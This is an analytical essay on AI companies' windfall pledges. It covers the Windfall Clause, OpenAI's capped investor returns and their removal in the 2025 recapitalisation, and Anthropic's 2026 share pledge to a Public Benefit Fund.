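Founders can avoid these problems by giving away their own shares. If a founder owns 10% of a $1 trillion company and promises to donate 80% of that stake, charities will receive $80 billion and the other shareholders will still own 90% of the company. If the company itself gave $80 billion, those shareholders would bear $72 billion of the cost.

Investors might worry that a founder who has promised to give away a fortune will care less about adding to it. But a founder who is eager to give may work just as hard for the charities' sake.

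The main weakness of personal pledges is that they cover only what founders own. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* gives 10% as an example of the stake a founder-CEO might keep after fast growth with little outside capital, and notes that a hired chief executive would have much less. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as a reason to seek pledges from companies. Only a few companies could plausibly earn a windfall, while the group of people who could end up owning a share of one is much larger and harder to predict. They also expect companies to respond more to public pressure than individuals would.

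Founders may commit more if they are asked early. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research by Christian Kellner and others finding that people commit more to charity before they know whether they will win a prize than they donate after winning it.

A commenter on the same essay proposed a compromise in which the company makes the donation but shareholders decide where it goes, in proportion to their holdings. An investor who already gives to charity could then reduce other gifts by the same amount and lose nothing. This would help wealthy philanthropists but not pension funds, which have no charitable budget to cut.

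### Terms that investors can rely on

Investors may charge for uncertainty about a pledge as well as for its expected cost. An investor who cares only about averages should treat a clause that seems equally likely to take 5% or 15% of a windfall like one certain to take 10%. But investors may suspect that vague terms will hurt them. Managers who want to be generous with other people's money could interpret the terms broadly, and managers know more than outsiders about how they intend to interpret them.

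Small drafting choices can also create large risks. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that the 2020 clause applies to pre-tax profit, so if governments raised taxes sharply after a breakthrough, a company's tax and donation could together exceed its profits. With a 50% rate under the clause and a 55% tax that allowed no deduction for the donation, the company would owe $1.05 on an additional dollar of profit. The essay treats this as a curiosity that could easily be fixed by counting profit after tax.

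O'Keefe and colleagues want obligations that outsiders can easily understand and check. A body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for world output, and the company would report the profits of all its subsidiaries together. Precise terms like these let investors work out the most they could lose. They also make disputes less likely and courts more willing to enforce the promise. Delaware law gives later investors some further certainty, because shareholders generally have only three years from the signing to challenge the clause in court.

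Better enforcement doesn't necessarily make a pledge cheaper for investors, because a promise the company can easily escape costs them very little. Such a promise is also worth very little to the public. The best terms for both investors and the public would state clearly what the company owes and make it hard to avoid paying.

Under English law, a developer may find it fairly easy to avoid paying cash it has promised. If it breaks its promise shortly before earning a windfall, a court can award damages for the beneficiaries' lost chance of payment, unless the court considers that chance too speculative. A judge might well doubt that any company is about to earn 1% of world output, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. If the developer expected only a 40% chance of having to pay the full amount, breaking a promise to give 10% of its profits would cost it 4% of its profits on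 average, plus legal fees.

Courts can also order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. They usually refuse if money would be adequate compensation, which makes a promise to pay money hard to enforce this way. They also refuse if the other party gave nothing in return. But they are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that the beneficiary could not buy elsewhere, such as shares in a private company. A listed company's shares would need some unusual feature for the same reasoning to apply.

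A clause that pays in shares therefore has an advantage unrelated to its cost to investors. A trust that has owned its shares since the signing is in an even stronger position, because it does not need a court to make the company issue them. O'Keefe and colleagues add that managers would owe beneficiaries who hold stock the same kind of duties they owe other shareholders.

Shares are less useful if the company sells its technology. A developer could sell a promising division to a company that has made no pledge, take the buyer's shares as payment, and distribute them to its own shareholders. An English court would be unlikely to undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. A trust with ordinary shares would still receive its part of the distribution, but one with very junior shares might receive nothing, because the developer would have sold the technology before the windfall arrived.

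## How much capital OpenAI raised while returns were capped

OpenAI is the main real-world test of whether investors withhold money from a signatory or charge more for providing it. From 2019 to September 2024, OpenAI capped the returns of all its investors. In those years it raised about $13 billion and released ChatGPT, which made it the best-known AI company in the world. The test ends in September 2024 because investors in the next round, that October, expected the company to drop its caps.

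### How the caps worked

OpenAI introduced the caps because it needed more money than donors would give. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to donate billions of dollars and wanted a financial return. OpenAI therefore sold them capped claims on its future profits. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

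Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm was one of the first investors. It paid $50 million for 5% of the company, at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026). The first-round cap of 100 times the investment limited the firm's return to $5 billion. If its share of OpenAI's profits came to $20 billion, the nonprofit would get the $15 billion above the cap.

Khosla wrote to his own investors to apologise for how "foolhardy" the deal looked. He was investing in a nonprofit with no clear way to make money, and the amount was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years. Those risks would have been the same without a cap on returns.

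The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* describes a court exhibit that lists four other early investors. Reid Hoffman's foundation put in $50 million, the University of Michigan $20 million, a fund of the start-up incubator Y Combinator $10 million, and a trust of the Google engineer Paul Buchheit $3 million. Together with Khosla's firm, they invested $133 million, so a 100-fold cap would let them receive up to $13.3 billion. The exhibit also gives a target value of $2 billion for Michigan's stake. This is almost certainly the cap, since it is exactly 100 times the investment, although the article treats it as the stake's current worth.

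A very risky investment can be worthwhile even with returns capped at 100 times the original sum. To earn 10% a year for ten years, an investor has to receive 2.6 times the original sum on average. If the investment either pays out at the cap or loses everything, a 2.6% chance of success is enough.

The multiples fell in later rounds, as OpenAI had expected. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online collection of public statements about the cap, quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that it was "single digits now". He seems to have meant the multiple for new investors.

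Fortune (2023) reported from company documents that Microsoft could make as much as $92 billion from its investment in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same figure for investments of about $13 billion, so the cap averaged about seven times what Microsoft invested. If the investment would either reach that cap or return nothing, Microsoft would have needed about a 37% chance of success for an expected return of 10% a year over ten years.

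The $92 billion figure came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million, accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose. When his lawyer called the return "not bad", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the outcome could also have been zero or negative.

Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports an estimate of all the caps combined. David Schizer, a tax law expert who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone in full. The nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million value placed on the intellectual property it had contributed. So the nonprofit, which represented the public, would receive about 2% of the first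 $275 billion and everything after that.

### Limits that rise by 20% a year

The 2023 agreement also let the caps rise over time. GeekWire reports that a footnote in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board mentioned a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. Luciano-Adams writes that the caps would also rise with inflation. The table's figures exclude inflation and are based on the assumption that the 20% increase applied to every investor, as Schizer's testimony suggests.

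| Number of yearly increases | Original limit multiplied by | A 100-fold cap becomes | Microsoft's limit | All limits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100-fold | $92 billion | $275 billion |
| 5 | 2.5 | 249-fold | $229 billion | $684 billion |
| 10 | 6.2 | 619-fold | $570 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Suppose OpenAI paid out nothing for years and then had $1 trillion to distribute. Under the original limits, the nonprofit would get $725 billion after everyone else had received their maximum. After five increases in the limits, it would get $316 billion. After ten, the limits would total more than $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would get nothing.

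The increases also protect investors against delay, because a limit that grows faster than the discount rate becomes more valuable the longer investors wait. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $92 billion due in ten years is worth about $35 billion today. If the limit has grown to $570 billion by then, the most Microsoft could receive is worth about $220 billion today.

*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the increase in the cap. Press reports revealed it in 2023, the year of Microsoft's largest investment. If Microsoft made the increase a condition of investing, then investors did demand something in return for accepting a cap, and OpenAI provided it by weakening its pledge to the public. The available records don't show who proposed the increase.

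### The rounds and the rivals

Quartz (2026) lists Microsoft's investments in OpenAI as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The table compares OpenAI's fundraising with the main rounds of three start-ups that had no caps on returns: Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021; Inflection, founded in 2022; and Musk's xAI, founded in 2023. The rivals' figures are the sums announced or widely reported at the time, and some are commitments to invest in stages.

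| Year | OpenAI, with caps | Rivals without caps |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $133 million from five early investors, at a valuation of about $1 billion; $1 billion from Microsoft | Not yet founded |
| 2021 | Up to $2 billion from Microsoft | Anthropic: $124 million |
| 2022 | No new round announced | Anthropic: $580 million; Inflection: $225 million |
| 2023 | $10 billion from Microsoft, while insiders were arranging to sell shares at a valuation of about $29 billion | Anthropic: $450 million, up to $4 billion from Amazon and up to $2 billion from Google; Inflection: $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion |
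| 2024, to September | Seeking $7 billion at a valuation of up to $150 billion | xAI: $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion |

OpenAI raised nearly twice as much as Anthropic, the next highest at about $7 billion. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, doesn't appear in the table because Google funded it with profits from its other businesses. The last OpenAI entry comes from Fortune (2024), which reported on documents shown to potential investors.

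Nearly all of OpenAI's money came from Microsoft, which had reasons to invest that an ordinary fund would not have. GeekWire reports that in return for its first $1 billion, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud services than from its capped investment. The cap did not apply to cloud revenue. By the time of the trial, Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, according to recorded testimony by Michael Wetter, who works on its corporate deals.

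Part of the investment may also have returned to Microsoft as payment for computing. Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, could not establish whether the planned $10 billion was all cash or included Microsoft's services. The same complication applies to Anthropic, whose largest backers also sell cloud computing.

Microsoft was also due to recover its money early. Fortune (2024) describes a deal that gave it 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its $13 billion investment. This made a moderate success more valuable to Microsoft, which may have partly offset what it would lose to the cap in an extreme success. But an investor might have demanded the same priority from any company losing so much money.

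Venture capital firms are a better test because they don't sell computing to OpenAI. Mathews and Kahn cite a report that Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global, Bedrock Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had bought existing shares at a valuation of about $20 billion. They found that investors were "clamoring" to buy more in early 2023, at about $29 billion, even though start-up funding was getting scarcer. The buyers paid employees and other insiders, so these sales raised no new money for OpenAI. But they show that investors with only a financial interest would buy shares with capped returns, and at a rising price.

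### When the caps began to matter

A first-round investor reaches a 100-fold cap when:

value of the company = 100 × its value when the investor bought in ÷ fraction of the original stake left after dilution

Khosla's firm bought in at a valuation of $1 billion, so it would reach its cap when OpenAI was worth $100 billion without dilution, or $200 billion if later rounds halved its stake. Some outside observers have guessed that OpenAI was worth as much as $3 billion in 2019, which would raise the threshold to $300 billion before dilution. OpenAI's valuation was approaching $150 billion in September 2024 and reached $300 billion in 2025, so the first investors probably reached their caps around then, or came close.

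Comparing the combined limit with OpenAI's valuation is another way to date the change. In early 2023, the $275 billion that OpenAI could owe under its caps was more than nine times its valuation of $29 billion. By September 2024, it was 1.8 times a valuation of $150 billion. If the valuation kept growing at a similar pace, even raising the caps by 20% a year would not keep them far above it.

By October 2025, the cap would have limited Microsoft's return. OpenAI's restructuring that month replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares and left Microsoft with 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft's old limit, after one 20% increase, would have been about $110 billion plus an adjustment for inflation.

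But investors start to lose expected value well before a company's valuation reaches the cap, because the valuation is an average of good and bad outcomes. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of being worth $25 billion and a 20% chance of being worth $300 billion, so that it is worth $80 billion on average. An investor whose cap takes effect at $100 billion would see:

0.8 × $25 billion + 0.2 × $100 billion = $40 billion

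The cap has already halved the value of that investor's stake, even though the company's valuation is still below the level at which the cap takes effect. OpenAI's first investors may have been in a similar position by early 2024, when employees sold shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. OpenAI had received the investors' money long before, so the loss could no longer affect whether they invested, but it did give them a reason to want the caps removed.

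### Whether the caps were harmless

OpenAI's lead over other start-ups might suggest that the caps did no damage. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who opposed the restructuring, argued that a 100-fold cap "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". His argument appears in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter article on the 2025 settlement with state regulators. It is convincing for the first round, but it leaves out Microsoft's much lower cap, which applied to nearly all the money.

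Alternatively, the caps may have been harmless only while they were too high to matter. In July 2019, Hood observed that Microsoft's cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and wrote that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Obsolete argues from the caps' removal that investors had begun to see a real chance of reaching them. The caps would cost investors money only if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors otherwise had little reason to fight for their removal.

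The record fits this explanation better. OpenAI easily sold capped claims when their combined limit was nine times the company's value, and it began removing the caps when the limit was less than twice its value. The timing doesn't prove that the caps were the reason for the change, because OpenAI was also trying to change its governance and raise much larger sums.

Microsoft's decision is hard to explain if it was betting on AI transforming the economy. Obsolete uses estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to describe a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft's original $92 billion cap would be about 0.3% of that, whereas an uncapped 27% stake would be worth more than $8 trillion. Microsoft either thought such an outcome very unlikely or cared more about the cloud business and access to the technology. The internal emails suggest the second explanation is at least partly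 right. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had become "very, very worried" about how far the company was behind Google in training AI models. Bill Gates was sceptical of the investment because he wanted Microsoft to build its own AI.

Those emails are from a partial record, since most of the newly released documents were exhibits that Musk's lawyers chose to support his case. An executive who objected strongly to the cap might not appear in them, and neither would a fund that turned OpenAI down. Nadella testified that Microsoft took the risk when no one else would. If others did refuse, the cap could have been one reason, along with OpenAI's lack of a product and the nonprofit's control.

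Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk testified he had accepted the investments of 2019 and 2021 because investors' returns were capped. He considered capped returns consistent with a charitable mission, unless the limits were so high that profits were effectively unlimited. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him, he said, "It depends on how high the cap is." Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that if the cap was "super high", OpenAI was "really a for-profit".

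Musk was seeking up to $134 billion in damages and owned a competing AI company, but the point holds regardless of his motives. A cap can also be high either as a multiple of the investment or as a dollar total. The early investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, but the five in the court exhibit could receive only $13.3 billion between them. Microsoft's were capped at about seven times its investment, and it could receive $92 billion. The multiple matters more to an investor deciding whether to buy, while the public can see from the total how much the company has to earn before the nonprofit receives the excess.

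By either measure, OpenAI's caps were much stricter than the Windfall Clause would have been. In principle, they gave the nonprofit every dollar above $275 billion, not counting the caps' annual increases. Under the clause's 2020 schedule, a company valued at 20 times profit would owe nothing until it was worth over $2 trillion, and the rate would then start at 1%. Investors who accepted OpenAI's terms in 2023 would have had little financial reason to refuse a company for having signed the clause instead.

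The record cannot show how much OpenAI would have raised without caps. If the caps cost it 30% of its potential funding, it would have raised about $18.6 billion without them, rather than $13 billion. OpenAI could have lost that much and still been well ahead of Anthropic and xAI, which were younger and had no product as popular as ChatGPT, so comparing it with them can't reveal a loss of that size.

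The share sales have the same limitation. In the earlier example of a developer with a 10% chance of enormous success, a five-fold cap lowered the price a new investor would pay by 38%. If the caps had an effect that large in early 2023, uncapped shares would have sold at a valuation of about $47 billion instead of $29 billion. Measuring the difference would require offers for capped and uncapped shares at the same time, and no such offers are public.

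## Why OpenAI's return caps were removed

The contracts for OpenAI's next two funding rounds specified what investors could do if the company kept its old structure, which gives some idea of how much the caps mattered to them.

### Money that depended on a new structure

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led the round, and Khosla's firm and Microsoft also invested. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish changing its structure within two years.

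Accounts differ on what would happen if OpenAI missed the deadline. The Peak, drawing on documents the New York Times had seen, reports that the investment would turn into debt. PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring* reports that OpenAI would return the money. Either way, the investors would stop being part-owners and OpenAI would owe them $6.6 billion. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2024), so an immediate refund would have been difficult.

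The Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a much larger round in March 2025. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. But SoftBank would commit only $10 billion in December unless OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances.

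A company's waterfall is the order in which it pays those with a claim on its profits. Under OpenAI's waterfall, profits went to investors and employees up to their caps and the rest went to the nonprofit, so SoftBank's condition applied directly to the pledge.

Press estimates of the total at risk ranged from about $19 billion to $26.6 billion. Each figure matches the $6.6 billion from 2024 plus part of the 2025 round, although the reports may have calculated it differently.

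| What the estimate counts | At risk in the 2025 round | Including the $6.6 billion from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole round, if co-investors paid their $10 billion regardless | $10 billion | $16.6 billion |
| SoftBank's own December payment, falling from $22.5 billion to $10 billion | $12.5 billion | $19.1 billion |
| The whole December payment, falling from $30 billion to $10 billion | $20 billion | $26.6 billion |

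The $10 billion figure follows from an NBC Philadelphia report that SoftBank's contribution would shrink from $30 billion to $20 billion while other investors still paid $10 billion. SoftBank's terms allow this, because money from co-investors would not reduce its own minimum payment in December. But the terms don't guarantee the co-investors would pay. PYMNTS counts half of the $40 billion as dependent on the restructuring, which matches the $20 billion figure.

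On the highest estimate, 57% of the money in the two rounds depended on the new structure. Investors could have reclaimed or withheld at most that share, and they might have chosen to take back less. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $500 billion after a sale of existing shares. At the higher valuation, a $100 million investment made in October 2024 was worth about $318 million before dilution. The investor would gain from a refund only if keeping the caps cut the value of that stake by more than two-thirds.

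SoftBank also had a reason to go ahead. It had agreed to buy at a valuation of $300 billion, so its $22.5 billion would buy shares worth about $37.5 billion at the later price. But buyers at that price probably expected OpenAI to remove the caps, so SoftBank's gain might have been much smaller if OpenAI had kept them.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI (2024) explained its plans in a December statement, saying that it needed more money than it had imagined. In 2019, it had estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Major companies were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. At this scale, it wrote, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A public benefit corporation with ordinary shares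 would let it raise money on terms similar to its competitors'.

This closely matches the objection that O'Keefe and colleagues raised against their own proposal. OpenAI had limited its investors' returns and concluded that it could not raise enough money on those terms while its rivals offered ordinary shares. But a company that wants to drop a promise has a reason to blame its investors. The caps also applied to employees' stakes, so OpenAI's staff stood to gain from the change. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new arrangement as a way to attract and retain talent as well as raise capital.

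The December plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have owned shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science, while the new corporation ran OpenAI. OpenAI complained that under the old structure its board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing it.

Campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* points out that Altman had told Congress that OpenAI's governance safeguards were important. The signatories argue that OpenAI had not adequately explained why safeguards that were important in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024.

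In May, OpenAI (2025) revised the plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) observed that the revised plan took Altman only partway towards separating the company from the nonprofit.

OpenAI would still remove the caps. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services widely available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. He called the capped-profit structure complex and argued that it had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did now that there were many strong AGI companies.

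### Whether caps suit only a dominant developer

Altman's claim is reasonable as an argument about the public interest. A cap would stop investors from keeping nearly all the gains from AGI if one company captured most of them, but it would be less necessary if ten companies divided the gains, since no single group of investors would become so rich. The claim doesn't explain why investors wanted the cap removed, because a cap they never expected to reach would cost them almost nothing.

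Competition reduces the amount investors can expect to lose to a fixed dollar limit on their returns. Suppose OpenAI will be worth $2 trillion if it dominates AI and $100 billion if it doesn't. Under the 2023 agreement, its investors can receive at most $275 billion in total. For simplicity, assume they would receive everything without the limit.

| Chance that OpenAI dominates | Investors' claims without the limit | Investors' claims with the limit | Loss |
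|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,050 billion | $188 billion | 82% |
| 10% | $290 billion | $118 billion | 59% |
| 2% | $138 billion | $104 billion | 25% |

On this arithmetic, existing investors should have minded the caps less as rivals caught up.

New investors can have the opposite problem, because their cap is a multiple of what they pay. Suppose they will receive either seven times their money or nothing. If the chance of success is 50%, they receive 3.5 times their money on average. If competition reduces the chance to 10%, they receive 0.7 times, which is a loss. OpenAI could not solve this by selling shares more cheaply, because the most an investor could receive would fall with the price. It would have to offer a multiple above ten for them to profit on average at those odds.

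That example exaggerates the problem OpenAI faced in 2024. OpenAI had $3.7 billion in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS, so investors could hope for a return even if it never dominated the field. Still, investors accept a low multiple more readily from a company that is very likely to win.

Competition also gives investors an alternative. When there is only one serious developer, anyone who wants to invest in AGI has to accept its terms. By 2024, Anthropic and xAI were both selling shares without caps. The Peak reports that OpenAI asked its backers in the October round to avoid investing in rival start-ups, which suggests it was worried about losing investment to them. Investors might still have bought capped shares at a low enough price, but OpenAI's earlier owners would have had to give up more of the company.

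Altman's claim is therefore plausible if it is about bargaining power. Competition can make investors less willing to accept a cap even while it makes a windfall less likely. Caps may thus be harder to use in a close race, where losing funding would also do the most damage.

### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, converting the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and replacing the capped claims with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

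Microsoft had considerable bargaining power because, as NBC Philadelphia reported, the conversion needed its approval. JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* reports that Microsoft's return is no longer capped, but that its licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. The article also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments are now limited to $38 billion.

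Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth and when it reaches that value. The table compares the nonprofit's new stake with what it would have received under the caps. The table assumes that OpenAI distributes its entire value at once and that the combined limit starts at $275 billion and grows by 20% a year. It leaves out inflation, the warrant described below, any later dilution, and the roughly $6 billion the nonprofit was due within the $275 billion.

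| Value of OpenAI | Original caps | Caps after five yearly increases | Caps after ten yearly increases | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $225 billion | $0 | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $316 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9.3 trillion | $8.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

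If L is the combined limit, the two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount when OpenAI is worth:

L ÷ 0.74

The break-even value is about $372 billion under the original caps, $925 billion after five increases and $2.3 trillion after ten. The nonprofit does better with the stake below these values and with the caps above them.

The table also leaves out the investors who arrived after the 2023 agreement and put in about $47.6 billion over the two rounds. Under the old structure with a sevenfold cap, they could have received another $333 billion before the nonprofit got the excess. The combined limit would have risen to about $608 billion even without yearly increases, and the point at which the caps became better for the nonprofit would have risen to about $820 billion.

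A single valuation can also be an average of very different outcomes. Suppose OpenAI has an 80% chance of being worth $125 billion and a 20% chance of being worth $2 trillion, for an average of $500 billion. The nonprofit's 26% stake would be worth $130 billion on average. Its claim under the original caps would be worth $345 billion, because it would have a 20% chance of receiving $1.725 trillion. After ten increases in the caps, that claim would be worth only $59 billion.

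The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would then be worth more than $5 trillion. The number of extra shares depends on how far the price exceeds the tenfold target.

Suppose the warrant covers shares equal to 10% of the company, an invented figure, and the price rises twentyfold. The target price is half the final price, so the Foundation gains half the value of those shares, or about 5% of the company before dilution. If the company is worth $10 trillion, that would add $500 billion to the Foundation's $2.6 trillion stake. Under the old structure, after fifteen yearly increases in the caps, the Foundation would have received about $5.8 trillion.

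The warrant is already worth a lot on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, which are apparently the warrant.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), stressed a different advantage of the stake, writing that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Under the caps, it might have waited decades for OpenAI to pay off its investors. The Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI, but it awarded only about $41 million in grants in 2025.

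The recapitalisation replaced a pledge to give the public almost everything above a high limit on investors' returns with one that gives it about a quarter of the company at every level of success. Investors have been willing to fund OpenAI on these terms. In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026).

### Caps, control, complexity and a stock market listing

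OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025 makes it possible to separate the effect of the caps from that of nonprofit control. SoftBank's published condition concerned the waterfall and did not mention control. OpenAI then kept the nonprofit in charge, and SoftBank still paid in full. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) adds that co-investors wanted more shares than were on offer and contributed $11 billion instead of the planned $10 billion. Nonprofit control may have worried some investors, especially after the board briefly removed Altman in 2023, but it did not prevent this funding round.

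The conversion addressed one of OpenAI's earlier complaints about governance. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to consider shareholders' interests as well as the mission, so investors' interests gained some weight in board decisions, even though the nonprofit still chose the directors. *Not For Private Gain* contrasts this outcome with the original proposal, which would have left the nonprofit entirely separate, with no explicit connection to AI safety.

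The caps are harder to separate from the complexity of the old structure. New investors had to consider different caps for different rounds, yearly increases, and Microsoft's priority claim on profits. In December, Fortune (2024) also reported that if OpenAI achieved AGI, its investors would receive none of the financial benefits because of how the company would license the technology. For an investor betting on AGI, that restriction could matter more than a cap.

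SoftBank's condition covered the whole waterfall, so it does not show which of these terms SoftBank minded most. OpenAI could have tried to simplify the terms while keeping a cap, for example by giving every new investor the same multiple. Its public statements don't mention such an offer, so they don't show whether investors would have accepted one.

The prospect of a stock market listing gave OpenAI another reason to remove the caps. Stock market investors expect a company's ordinary shares to be worth the same as each other, but under the caps, how much a stake could still earn depended on the funding round in which OpenAI had sold it. Under SoftBank's 2025 contract, its preferred shares would become common stock if OpenAI went public. That December, SiliconANGLE cited reports of a possible listing in 2027, with OpenAI selling at least $60 billion of stock at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.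 CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that in 2026 the company, by then valued at $852 billion, took a formal step towards a listing. The Windfall Clause would not create the same problem, because it would reduce the profits behind every share equally.

Testimony in Musk's lawsuit supports the view that OpenAI needed the restructuring to get its money. According to JBizNews, Taylor testified that SoftBank and Thrive had made their investments conditional on it. SoftBank's published terms and the refund right in the Thrive-led round are consistent with his testimony, though SoftBank had promised part of its money unconditionally.

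Testimony about motives is less reliable, because both sides had a lot at stake. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from former OpenAI figures.

The verdict on 18 May 2026 did not settle why OpenAI removed the caps, because the jury found for the defendants on the ground that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the nine jurors decided within two hours. Musk had asked the court to undo the conversion and award any damages to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

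As Obsolete argues, investors' insistence on removing the caps suggests they saw a real chance that their returns would exceed them, unless they were really objecting to other parts of the waterfall.

But investors could want the caps removed without expecting a windfall. Someone who bought shares in October 2024 with a sevenfold cap would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth about $1.1 trillion, ignoring dilution. A company valued at 20 times its profit would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause until it was worth about twice that, so an investor could reasonably refuse the cap and still accept the clause.

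SoftBank might be harder to persuade. In its 2025 announcement, it justified the investment partly by its mission to bring about artificial superintelligence, so it had more reason than most investors to care about profits larger than any company has ever earned.

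## The share pledges of 2026 and how investors responded

OpenAI's backers had insisted on ordinary shares. Anthropic's pledge tests whether investors will buy them in a company that is giving some of its shares away. Anthropic announced the pledge on 18 October 2026 and went public a month later, so investors knew about it before they bought.

### What Anthropic committed

Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund as a wholly owned limited liability company and made the first gift of shares subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later it filed its S-1, the disclosure document US companies submit before selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports from the filing that Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into the fund, about 5% of the company, which suggests that stockholders had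 approved the gift by then. The shares came from the company rather than an existing owner, so they were presumably new and diluted the other stockholders' stakes.

The fund holds Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public but generally carry no votes. Class N shares usually become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If the fund sold all its shares at once, it would put three-quarters as many on the market as the public offering did, which could temporarily lower the price.

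As the fund's only owner, Anthropic decides what it gives and when. The company has mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI, and has ruled out lobbying and political giving. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the company promised more details about the fund's governance in the coming months. They add that a private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, while an LLC has no such obligation. A foundation with $70 billion in holdings would have to distribute $3.5 billion a year.

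As long as Anthropic owns the fund, its stockholders still indirectly own the fund's shares. They lose the shares' value only when the fund gives the shares away, or sells them and spends the money. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

Doubt about whether a gift of shares will happen makes it much cheaper in expectation. If investors see a 60% chance that the fund eventually gives everything away and a 40% chance that it gives nothing, the expected cost of a 5% gift is 3% of the company. Delay alone doesn't reduce the cost much, because the shares should grow in value along with the company.

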